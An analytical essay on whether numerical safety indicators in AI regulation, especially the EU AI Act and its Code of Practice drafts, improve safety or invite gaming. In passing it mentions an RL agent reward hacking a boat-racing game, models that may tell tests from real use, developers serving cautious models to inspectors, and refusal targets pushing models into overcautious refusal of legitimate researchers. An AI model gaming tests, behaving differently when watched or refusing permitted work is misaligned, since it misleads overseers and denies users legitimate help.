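# Key performance indicators in AI safety regulation: whether they improve safety or create perverse incentives

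## What a safety indicator is and where it enters AI law

A key performance indicator (KPI) is a defined measure, usually with a target, that a regulator or firm uses to judge whether the firm is meeting an obligation. Hospital managers use KPIs for waiting times, and airlines use them for late departures. In AI regulation, candidates include the share of dangerous requests a model refuses in a test, the number of days a developer spends testing a model before release, and the number of people driverless cars injure per million miles. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

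Numbers like these appeal to regulators because inspectors can check them. But a firm can sometimes improve a number without making anything safer, and it has more reason to try when the number has greater consequences for the firm. The question is whether attaching consequences to such numbers makes AI safer or only improves the numbers.

### From a duty to a number

Nobody can observe the safety of an AI model directly. An official can look at a test score, a log file or a list of employees with access to a server, but calling a model safe is a judgement about harms that mostly have not happened yet. The developer also knows far more about the model than the official does. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives this as one reason to doubt that regulators can specify the right conduct in advance. It adds that AI systems differ so much from one another, and change so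 fast, that even a well-informed regulator could not foresee every path they might take. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which would mean that an official cannot simply take the developer's word.

Yet the law imposes duties in just these unobservable terms. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to those models. To judge whether a firm has mitigated enough, an official needs something to observe, which is the indicator, and the level the official expects it to reach is the target. The indicator is nearly always a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the rule is about.

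An indicator can meet its target while the problem it stands for remains. Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI tools from discriminating by race and bans race as an input variable. An inspector can verify that the variable is absent, but as Coglianese and Crum point out, the model may still learn to discriminate by using zip codes, which can correlate with race. Gaming means improving an indicator without improving what it stands for, or while making it worse. It doesn't require bad faith, since an engineer who is given a target number will usually just work on the number. Goodhart's law is the general tendency of a measure to become less useful once people are rewarded for changing it.

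*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps for turning a duty into measurable thresholds. Someone, ideally a regulator, first sets a risk tolerance, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables an attacker to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then picks a "key risk indicator", for instance the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and a "key control indicator", for instance the success rate of the safeguards around the released model. Each indicator gets a threshold, and if the hacking score passes its threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs. Fixing any two of the risk tolerance and the two thresholds determines the third.

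In an invented example, experts judge that a model with a given hacking score would create a 40% yearly chance of such an attack without safeguards, and that safeguards reduce this chance in proportion to the share *c* of attempts they block. The tolerance then requires 0.40 × (1 − *c*) ≤ 0.10, so *c* must be at least 75%. An inspector can check whether the safeguards block 75% of attempts, but the 40% is an expert judgement (Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in repeated rounds). If the true figure is 80%, a developer that blocks exactly 75% of attempts leaves a 20% yearly chance of an attack, twice the tolerated risk.

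*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' safety frameworks, the written policies in which they explain how they will assess and reduce severe risks and when they will not proceed. One developer received 6% for its control indicators. It had promised "rigorous security protocols" for models with frontier capabilities but had not defined "rigorous". It also calculated a score out of 64 for the risk remaining after its precautions but set no ceiling on that score, which the evaluators noted it could easily have done.

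### Inputs, processes, outputs and outcomes

Safety indicators can measure anything from the effort a firm makes to the harm that people suffer. An input indicator measures what a firm puts in, such as the time it gives testers. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that providers can use to show compliance with the AI Act, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. A process indicator measures what the firm then does, such as the share of its tests that it repeats every six months. An output indicator measures what that work directly produces, such as the share of trial attacks that a model's safeguards block. An outcome indicator measures the resulting harm or safety, such as injuries per million miles in driverless cars.

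Inputs are easy to check and fully under the firm's control, but linking them to safety requires many assumptions. For 20 days of testing to prevent a harm, the testers have to use the days well, find the dangerous ability and persuade the developer to act, and the developer's fix has to hold against a real attacker. Any of these steps can fail without changing the number of days recorded. Outcome indicators don't require those assumptions, but they arrive late and reflect luck and other people's actions as well as the firm's conduct.

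Safety specialists also classify indicators by whether they change before harm occurs (leading) or count harm that has already occurred (lagging). Inputs, processes and outputs are mostly leading indicators, and outcomes are lagging ones. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, is hard to classify because it is both a past failure and a sign that something worse could happen.

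Lagging indicators carry very little information about rare disasters. Campos and colleagues cite aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence from accident records alone, a regulator would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure. (At exactly one per billion, the chance of seeing none in three billion hours is e⁻³, about 5%.) No aircraft has that record when it enters service, so the evidence has to come from tests and analysis of its parts. A regulator worried about an AI catastrophe has the same problem and less evidence. Checking whether a test score predicts disasters would require a record of disasters, so the leading indicators this regulator most needs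 are also the hardest to validate.

### One duty in three kinds of rule

How legislators write a rule partly determines where an indicator sits on this chain. One example is the duty to prevent theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode what the model can do. RAND, an American research organisation, compares the weights to a developer's crown jewels because anyone who steals them can use the model for their own ends.

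A prescriptive rule states the specific means that a firm must use. For example, it might require a developer to encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security, keep the keys on a dedicated security chip, require multi-factor authentication, and check at least every six months who has access. The Code's security appendix includes all of these measures. An inspector can quickly verify the obvious indicators, such as the share of stored copies that are encrypted and the date of the last access review. Schuett and colleagues write that specific rules offer developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Encryption also does little to stop a thief who bribes an employee with legitimate access.

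A management-based rule requires a firm to plan, document and follow its own process for controlling risk. Under the Code, a developer defines a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers it means to keep out, then chooses measures to meet that goal. It must explain how the measures meet the goal in a report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The inspector can check that the plan exists, that it is current and that staff follow it, but these checks do not establish that theft has become less likely. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) states that management rules do not require firms to demonstrate a reduction in the risk of major incidents, and that doing so would be particularly hard for rare catastrophes.

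An outcome objective states the result and leaves the method to the firm. For example, it might require that attackers of a given strength be unable to steal the model's weights. Security researchers have terms for describing that strength. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a security firm's summary of a report that its chief executive co-wrote with RAND, lists 38 distinct attack methods and five security levels. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the top level as one that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. It is less clear what an inspector would measure. A year without a known theft could mean that security is good, but it could also mean that nobody seriously tried or that a theft went unnoticed. The practical substitute is to hire attackers and record how often they get in, which is again a proxy for security.

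The Code combines all three. Its security appendix lists each measure after the objective it serves, and a developer may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective and the developer justifies the change in its report. The six-monthly access check is therefore a default that a developer can replace on these terms.

Terminology varies by author. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) treats "performance-based", "outcomes-based" and "principles-based" as names for one approach, while The Regulatory Review criticizes the use of "performance-based" for management rules, which set no level of performance. Coglianese also distinguishes rules that target one contributor to a problem from rules that target the whole problem. "Prevent copying of weights to unmanaged devices" and "cause no catastrophe" both state outcomes, but only the first, narrower rule gives an inspector much to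 measure.

Legislators sometimes replace a duty to achieve a result with a duty to take steps towards it. The AI Act originally required firms that supply or use AI systems to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. A 2026 amendment, described in the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, changed this to a duty to take measures that support literacy. Firms once had to show what their employees understood, but can now show a record of training courses instead.

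### What the number is for

A number in a rule can also serve different purposes. It can trigger an obligation. Under the Code, a developer can skip independent outside testing for a model if its scores on relevant benchmarks (standard tests) are no higher than those of a "safe reference model" and some other conditions are also met. A number can be used to judge compliance, as when an inspector checks whether the last access review was more than six months ago. Or it can show a supervisor where to look without determining the outcome. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. The Code's signatories expressly recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

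An indicator's role in the law determines whether a firm benefits from a high or low number. If a high score on a hacking test brings extra duties, the developer benefits from a low score, and half-hearted testing is an easy way to get one. If a model must reach a pass mark for refusing dangerous requests, the developer benefits from a high score and may train the model for the test. If incident counts only prompt officials to look more closely, the developer is tempted to classify fewer events as incidents. The Code has some protection against abuse of its benchmark exemption. Signatories must leave a wide safety margin for measurement error, and they cannot claim the exemption if they have other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has materially increased.

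How hard a firm works to improve an indicator depends on what it stands to gain or lose. The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €20 billion in yearly sales, 3% is €600 million, which would pay for a great deal of work on a test score. An indicator that can delay a launch may matter even more. Firms have little reason to manipulate a figure in an annual report that nobody acts on, so it is probably fairly accurate, but it does not change anyone's behaviour either. Higher stakes make the firm try harder, but the regulator cannot be sure how much of that effort goes into safety.

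### Indicators in current AI law

KPIs appear by name in Article 56 of the AI Act, which governs codes of practice and is reproduced in full in DATUREX's *Codes of practice*. Paragraph 4 says the AI Office and the Board, a body of member-state representatives, "shall aim to ensure" that each code states its objectives and contains commitments or measures to achieve them, "including key performance indicators as appropriate". Under paragraph 5, the AI Office shall aim to ensure that participants report regularly on how they have implemented the commitments, the measures they have taken and the outcomes, "including as measured against the key performance indicators as appropriate". Paragraph 5 also requires that indicators and reporting commitments "reflect differences in size and capacity between various participants".

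This duty is weak. It falls on officials rather than companies and requires them only to aim at a result. Article 56 doesn't define a KPI, and it qualifies the indicators with "as appropriate" both times it mentions them. This left the Code's drafters free to drop the explicit KPIs that early drafts had proposed. Developers now set many of the thresholds themselves. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), their criteria for acceptable risk must include quantifiable risk tiers, at least one of which has not yet been reached. The language on size did affect the Code, which lets small and medium-sized signatories give less detail in their reports on each model. This concession reflects their limited capacity rather than lower risk, since a small firm can also build a dangerous model.

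The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but within Article 56 the amendment replaced only paragraph 6, so the wording on KPIs stands. The new text removes the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity across the Union. In the recitals to the amending regulation, the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament note that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Fines attach to the duties in the Act itself. A developer could therefore meet every number in the Code without proving that it complies with the Act, and missing one would not automatically mean that it had broken the Act.

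The Code still matters in practice because providers may rely on it to show that they meet those duties, which the AI Office has begun to ask about. The Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that the Office made its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, infers that the Office expects them either to have signed the Code or to be complying in some other way.

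China has gone furthest towards numerical targets. Its national standard for generative AI services sets minimum pass rates on tests of a model's answers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them choose most of its thresholds. New York's RAISE Act also relies on safety plans that developers write themselves, and requires them to report safety incidents to the state.

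## How a measure fails once it becomes a target

Goodhart's law dates from 1975, and its best-known wording combines several different claims. Some of them apply even if every firm is honest. They also differ on whether turning a number into a target only makes it uninformative or also damages the work it measures.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation through the money supply. There are several ways to measure money, and each central bank chose the measure that had so far tracked national income most steadily. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships between money and income had broken down by 1975. Some decline was expected after the oil shock and a property boom and bust, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.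 At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that statistical patterns "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon [them] for control purposes". He made the remark in passing, based on limited observation, and did not expect anyone to take it so seriously.

Goodhart also points out that authorities who set a target may overlook manipulation because they want to show that firms are meeting it. An AI regulator that has announced a target for developers would have the same reason not to examine their results too closely.

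Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, had presented a related argument in Hungary in May 1974. *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979) states two "pessimistic laws": the more heavily officials rely on a number, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves, illustrates both. Some officers put off recording complaints until they had solved them, which corrupted the number. Prosecutors also corrupted justice by giving burglars lighter sentences for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some they had not committed. Campbell admits that the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The idea was not new, since Campbell cites reviews from the 1950s of how production targets had distorted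 Soviet factories' output.

The popular version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ...", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an article about the auditing of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, connects it with examination results.

If a regulator sets a target for the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses, Goodhart's claim implies that refusal rates will stop predicting harm. Campbell's implies that the rates will become less trustworthy as more depends on them, and that developers' safety work will also get worse, perhaps because staff focus on refusals and neglect other dangers. Strathern treats the measure's failure as all-or-nothing and does not say whether the target does any other damage. Campbell's claim that the work itself gets worse therefore bears most directly on whether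 indicators create perverse incentives.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) apply Goodhart's law to developers that tune their work to a compliance test. But a measure can also fail without such tuning.

### Four ways to lose the connection with safety

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can break its statistical relationship with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The examples about AI developers below are invented.

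Regressional Goodhart is the simplest. Every imperfect score is partly luck, so picking the highest scorers also means picking lucky ones. Let a developer's measured safety be *M* = *G* + *e*, where *G* is its true safety and *e* is the error in the test. Assume that *G* and *e* are independent and that both are standard normal, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer then scores *M* = 2. Since *G* and *e* have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half the score, and the developer's expected true safety is only 1. The general formula is:

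E[*G* | *M*] = *M* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*e*))

If the test were more precise, with an error variance of 0.25, a developer with the same score would have an expected true safety of 1.6. With the original test, there is a 92% chance that the developer's true safety is below its score and an 8% chance that it is below the average developer's.

The same thing happens inside a company. If a developer tests ten versions of a model that vary in this way and releases the one with the highest score, it can expect that score to be about 2.2 and the model's true safety to be about 1.1. Manheim and Garrabrant write that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. But it is fairly harmless, because a higher score still indicates a safer model, and a regulator who knows roughly how large the errors are can correct for them.

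In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds the limits of its design. Suppose refusal rates among current AI models range from 70% to 95%, models with higher rates give attackers less help, and a regulator sets a target of 99.9%. To reach it, a developer might have to make its model refuse almost any question about viruses, including those from vaccine researchers, while determined attackers move to other models. The original data included no models that refused this much. The relationship can also fail when models gain a new ability. If a regulator bases a pass mark on models that cannot tell a test from real use, that mark could be worthless for a model that can.

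Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's own intervention breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal. Imagine that developers who spend more hours attacking their own models in tests have fewer accidents, but mainly because cautious managers both order more testing and delay risky releases. A rule requiring 2,000 hours of testing would not make managers more cautious, so accidents may hardly fall even if every firm complies honestly. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so starts grading students on the number of questions they ask. The students will probably ask a lot of questions that get in the way of learning.

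Only adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. A developer that knows which test the regulator will use can train its model on similar questions, or serve a more cautious version to accounts it suspects belong to inspectors, much as some carmakers programmed cars to pollute less during emissions tests. Manheim and Garrabrant treat "cobra effects", in which the regulator's own incentive creates the problem, as a separate case. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A regulator that rewarded developers for each security flaw they fixed might encourage them to write careless code so that they have more flaws to fix.

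These mechanisms often occur together but need different responses. Heavier penalties for cheating could deter the developer that detects inspectors. They would not help with the 2,000 hours, where nobody is cheating, and might make that problem worse by giving firms more reason to concentrate on the hours.

All four mechanisms also presuppose that the regulator has a coherent goal. Manheim notes that committees often choose a metric as a compromise between goals that conflict or were never clearly defined. This is a danger with AI "safety", which can mean preventing terrorist misuse, preventing discrimination or keeping control of the system, because no single score can track all three.

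### Work that nobody measures

Campbell's second law has a mathematical counterpart in economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Its leading example is the proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

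The same reasoning can be applied to a developer's safety team. The team spends *t*₁ hours on passing the required tests, which the regulator can measure, and *t*₂ hours looking for dangers that no test covers, which the regulator cannot measure. Both kinds of work draw on the same staff, so the cost *C* to the team depends only on the total. If the regulator rewards test work at a rate of *a* per hour, the team maximises:

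*a* × *t*₁ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

When the team moves an hour from the search for unknown dangers to the tests, it works the same total hours and earns an extra *a*. It therefore keeps moving hours until none are left for the search (*t*₂ = 0). In this model, even a tiny reward has that effect. If *a* is zero, the team gains nothing by moving hours and is willing to divide them as the regulator asks.

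Suppose, for example, that the team is happy to work 40 hours a week without a reward, that working a different total *T* costs it (*T* − 40)²/2, and that the public benefit is *t*₁ × *t*₂. With no reward, the regulator asks for 20 hours on each task and the benefit is 400. With a reward of 5 per hour, the team works 45 hours, five more than before, but spends them all on the tests, so the benefit is zero.

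Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the best contract can be a fixed wage that doesn't depend on measured performance, even when the measure is good. They use this to explain why so few employment contracts contain the strong incentives that simpler economic models predict.

The result holds only if the two tasks compete fully for the same effort, the unmeasured task is essential, and people are willing to do some work without a reward. If the tasks compete only partly, the best reward is smaller but not zero. Suppose that an hour of either task is worth 1 to the public and that each extra hour of testing displaces half an hour of open-ended work. The extra hour then has a net value of 0.5, and the best reward, ignoring risk, is also 0.5. Testing might instead make the open-ended work easier, for example because both use the same software. If each extra hour of testing adds half an hour of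 open-ended work, the best reward rises to 1.5. Whether a testing target crowds out other safety work therefore depends on how developers organise that work.

The assumption that people will do some useful work without being rewarded for it is the least reliable one for AI developers. A teacher on a fixed salary may teach well because they care about their pupils. A developer also has some reasons to look for dangers unprompted, such as its reputation and its staff's convictions, but customers and investors already give it a strong, easily measured reward for releasing capable models quickly. If the regulator offers only weak incentives for safety, the developer may move effort from both measured and unmeasured safety work into product development.

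In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer has two other options. The first is to encourage a task that is hard to measure by restricting competing tasks or rewarding them less. A regulator could forbid release until a review is complete, so that the developer gains less by rushing. The second is to give the measurable tasks to one person and the others to someone else with weaker incentives. A developer could similarly protect the budget of a team that looks for unfamiliar dangers, although the developer's executives would still set its size.

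### Stopping at the target and holding back

A target can influence which work a developer chooses to do. The way a regulator sets the target's level can also affect how well the developer chooses to perform. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in English health care, describes two such effects that were well documented in Soviet factories.

A threshold effect occurs when firms have no reason to do better than the target. Firms below it improve, but firms above it can let their performance slip. Suppose a regulator requires safeguards to block 90% of attempts at misuse. A small developer blocks 80% and a large one blocks 97%. The small developer improves to 90%. The large one relaxes its filters because they annoy customers, and now blocks only 91%. Both comply, and the simple average of their block rates has risen from 88.5% to 90.5%. But if the large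 developer receives 900 of every 1,000 attempts, the number that succeed has risen from 47 to 91.

A ratchet effect occurs when the regulator bases next year's target on this year's performance, so that doing well makes the following year harder. Bevan and Hood quote a saying about Soviet management that a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Suppose that a developer could block 96% of attempts now, and that each year's target is the previous year's result plus one percentage point. If it blocks 96% this year, it must block 97% next year and 98% the year after, at a cost that may rise steeply. It is better off blocking only 91% this year and improving by one point a year, reaching 96% in the sixth year. With 1,000 attempts a year, 390 would succeed over the six years, compared with 240 if it had blocked 96% throughout.

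Preventing both effects at once is hard. A target based on each firm's own record gives good performers a reason to keep improving but also a reason to hide what they can do, while a single target for everyone removes the reason to hide but lets the best firms slacken. Both effects also occur outside planned economies. REF's *Improving the Understanding and Use of Performance Indicators in Public Sector Management* reports that Hood's research found them in modern British public services.

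Bevan and Hood list four possible explanations when every firm reports that it has met its target. Performance may be good all round, firms may have neglected whatever nobody measures, they may have met the letter of the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or they may have manipulated the data. The regulator cannot tell which from the figures alone. Bevan and Hood also warn that gaming can spread, because an organisation that honestly reports a failure suffers for it while its less honest rivals do not, and may learn to copy them.

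### When the law names the wrong thing

A proxy can also fail because legislators chose it badly or because technology has changed since they did. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, says governance misspecification occurs when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics. The name comes from AI research, where proxies can also fail. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game but rewarded it for points instead of its place in the race. The system learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the course.

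Some rules cover too little. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". Soviet engineers then built a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circle, so it was never legally in orbit. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 set up royalties for digital copies of music. Congress expected people to use digital tape recorders, and the Act's definition of a digital music recording excluded anything stored on a computer hard drive. A court found that the Act therefore did not apply to an early MP3 player, and the law was obsolete within six years.

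Other rules cover too much. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but its definition was so broad that it included new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The state had to repeal and replace the law.

The closest parallel to a numerical AI target is the American control on computer exports in the 1990s. Officials wanted to keep supercomputers away from countries that might use them to design nuclear weapons, and they defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the limit six times, from 195 in 1991 to 85,000 in 2000. By then buyers could link large numbers of permitted machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine could keep that computing power from those countries. The government still kept the measure until 2006.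 The Institute expects limits based on the computing power used to train AI models to become outdated in a similar way.

The Institute's first recommendation is to avoid proxies where possible. American antitrust law, for example, directly forbids agreements in restraint of trade. But the Institute accepts that proxies are often worth using. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, yet drivers and police can apply it far more easily than an instruction to drive safely. Where legislators do use a proxy, the Institute advises them to state its purpose in the law, require regular reviews of whether it still works, and let officials update it quickly.

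The evidence for these remedies is mixed. The Institute acknowledges that there is little empirical research on purpose clauses and that agencies often treat reviews as box-ticking. One example gives quick updating more support. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia modified its products to comply and kept selling there. A year later, the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to the modified chips and brought the new rule into force in less than a week. But the supercomputer case suggests that updating has limits. Officials there repeatedly changed the number, although the problem was their choice of what to measure.

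### When a target still helps

Some targets can work for a long time, so Strathern's sentence is too strong if taken literally. Campbell himself thought that the American cost-of-living index seemed relatively resistant to distortion, even though officials relied on it. Manheim credits metrics with improvements in business, medicine, public safety and education.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out mathematically when a proxy fails and how badly. It again writes the proxy as the goal plus an error, *M* = *G* + *e*, and models optimisation by considering only cases where *M* exceeds a threshold, then raising that threshold without limit. If the proxy stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect. In the benign form, the proxy and the goal become uncorrelated among the highest-scoring cases, but the goal still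 rises to its maximum. In the weak form, the goal levels off below its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum.

Which form occurs depends largely on how common extreme errors are. Extreme values are vanishingly rare in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, while in a heavy-tailed one they are rare but occur often enough to matter. If true safety and the error are independent and both light-tailed, the result is benign. In the earlier regressional example, which meets these conditions, a developer with a score of 2 had an expected true safety of 1, and one with a score of 10 would have an expected true safety of 5. Among developers with scores above 10, the score would be a poor guide to which was safest, but all of them would probably be very safe.

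If true safety is light-tailed and the error is independent but heavy-tailed, the result is the weak form, because a very high score is then much more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional safety. A simplified case, adapted from the regressional example, shows why a stricter target can stop helping. Suppose that one developer in a thousand has obtained the test questions, which adds 10 points to its score. With a pass mark of 3, most of the developers that pass are honest, and the average true safety of all that pass is about 1.7. With a pass mark of 8, nearly all of those that pass have seen the questions, and the average is about 0.1, so passing is almost no evidence of safety.

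The strong form also requires large errors to go together with low values of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case with a heavy-tailed error in which this happens. In one version, doubling an already high threshold cuts the expected value of the goal to about a quarter. For AI developers, this would mean that the firms with the most inflated scores were also the least safe. That is quite plausible, because a firm with a dangerous model has more to gain from inflating its score than a firm that would pass anyway.

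A similar reversal can occur without heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign result for normal distributions assumes that the goal varies more than the error. Suppose instead that true safety has a variance of 1, score inflation has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, so less safe firms tend to inflate more. A firm's expected true safety then falls by 0.25 for each extra point of score. A firm that scores 2 points above average has an expected true safety 0.5 points below average, so a regulator who rewarded high scores would favour the more dangerous firms.

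Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation. Developers can never specify exactly what they want, and training never achieves exactly what they specify. Maier and colleagues think the resulting gap is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome, and that nobody can find the breaking point in advance. Their argument is about training AI systems and does not carry over directly to companies responding to a regulator, because a compliance department with a limited budget optimises much less forcefully than a training run does. The difference shrinks if a developer trains its model directly on the regulator's test, since training then optimises the indicator itself.

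The mathematics also does not show which form a particular safety test will take. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for research on how common heavy tails are in practice. In the meantime, the possibility of rare, huge errors is a reason to prefer moderate targets to extreme ones. Moderate targets would not help where the least safe developers inflate their scores the most, because even a score slightly above average could then be a sign of poor safety.

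## The indicators the EU drafted for AI developers and then dropped

The EU came close to giving frontier developers numerical safety targets. In December 2024 the experts drafting its Code of Practice published 49 KPIs for providers of models with systemic risk. One set a minimum share of research hours for exploratory safety work, and another set a minimum share of tests that had been reproduced. Less than three months later the experts deleted the list. It still shows what specialists came up with when they tried to write indicators for frontier AI, and many of the KPIs have the kinds of weaknesses that Goodhart and Campbell described.

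### Four versions of the Code

The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the working groups that wrote the Code. Their *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 14 November, planned a hierarchy of Measures, Sub-Measures and KPIs, with the KPIs as evidence that a developer had complied. They attributed the missing KPIs to lack of time. Under their outline, a developer that found its model had capability X would have to put mitigations Y in place, guided by KPIs Z. A severe risk might have many KPIs.

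The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed on 19 December and renamed the levels Commitments, Measures and KPIs. A Commitment was a general undertaking, a Measure was something more specific that the developer promised to do to fulfil it, and a KPI was a way of tracking the Measure. Under Commitment 10, for example, developers undertook to collect thorough evidence about their models' risks. Measure 10.2 committed them to using state-of-the-art model evaluations. KPI 10.2.1 then added a number: 80% of the evaluations that a developer used for the highest risk tier should be state of the art. (Risk tiers are levels of risk that each developer defines in its own safety framework.)

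The drafters called the KPIs preliminary, asked for comments by 15 January 2025, and received 336 submissions on the draft. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, kept the Commitments and Measures but stated that it "does not include KPIs and instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". It also told readers not to expect KPIs in the final version. *EU's AI Code of Practice* (Maiziere, 2025), a summary for members of the British trade body techUK, listed the removal of KPIs as a major change. The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, does not include KPIs.

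### What the 49 KPIs measured

The KPIs for models with systemic risk fall into ten groups by subject.

| Subject | Number of KPIs | Example and target |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of safety documents | 6 | Identified risks for which the developer has defined an unacceptable tier: 100% |
| Quality and repetition of tests | 10 | Evaluations for the highest risk tier that are state of the art: 80% |
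| Staff time | 3 | Research hours that go to exploratory safety research: 10% |
| Sharing tools and methods | 2 | New testing tools shared with at least five other organisations: 3 |
| Monitoring after release | 3 | Highest-tier risks monitored in at least three ways: 75% |
| Security of model weights | 2 | Copies of unreleased weights with all the listed protections: 100% |
| Responsibilities and assessments | 8 | An external auditor gives a positive assessment |
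| Access for outside researchers | 6 | Access within 30 days of a formal request |
| Whistleblowing | 6 | Staff awareness initiatives at least once a year |
| Publication | 3 | Report on the model published within five days of its release |

Of the 49 KPIs, 25 had a numerical target (22 percentages and three counts). One more was a percentage without a target. The other 23 were yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a document existed or whether the developer had met a deadline. The copyright chapter, which covered all general-purpose models, had another 16 KPIs, none of them numerical.

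Nine of the percentage indicators had a target of 100%. The other 13 had targets from 10% to 80%, and the drafters did not explain why they chose 75% for one indicator and 50% for another. The lower targets could produce the threshold effect that Bevan and Hood described, because a developer that already has state-of-the-art tests in 95% of cases could let the share fall to 80% and still comply.

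Almost all the KPIs measured inputs or processes. None measured harm or set a level for anything a model does, such as how often it helps with a dangerous request or its safeguards block an attack. The closest were the two security KPIs, which counted protected copies and access points, and those that depended on an assessor's verdict.

### What the targets would have rewarded

No developer ever reported against these KPIs, so what follows is an analysis of their incentives, not evidence of how firms behaved. The figures for individual firms are invented.

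Three of the KPIs measured the quality of the evaluations in a developer's Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office for each model. One set a target for the share of evaluations that were state of the art. Another required 75% of evaluations to have high validity, meaning that their results were sound and also informative about the model's behaviour outside the test. The third required half of the evaluations for the highest risk tier to have been reproduced. Suppose a report has ten evaluations, all for the highest tier, of which seven are state of the art, six have high validity and four have been reproduced by another team. The developer misses all three targets. If it removes two evaluations that didn't count towards any of them, the shares rise to 87.5%, 75% and 50%, which is enough to meet the validity and reproduction targets.

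| KPI | Target | With ten evaluations | With eight evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art (10.2.1) | 80% | 70% | 87.5% |
| High validity (10.3.1) | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| Reproduced (10.3.2) | 50% | 40% | 50% |

The developer now meets every target with less evidence than it had before. To reach 80% state of the art by adding evaluations, it would have needed five new ones, all state of the art, for a total of 12 out of 15. It could also have replaced one weak evaluation with a state-of-the-art one, which is presumably what the drafters wanted, but deleting two weak ones takes no work.

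Developers sometimes have good reason to delete an evaluation. The drafters wanted them to retire ineffective ones, such as benchmarks on which models already score close to the maximum, and the AI Office may learn almost nothing from two of those. The loss is more serious if a crude evaluation was the only one that covered some danger, but the percentages rise by the same amount in both cases.

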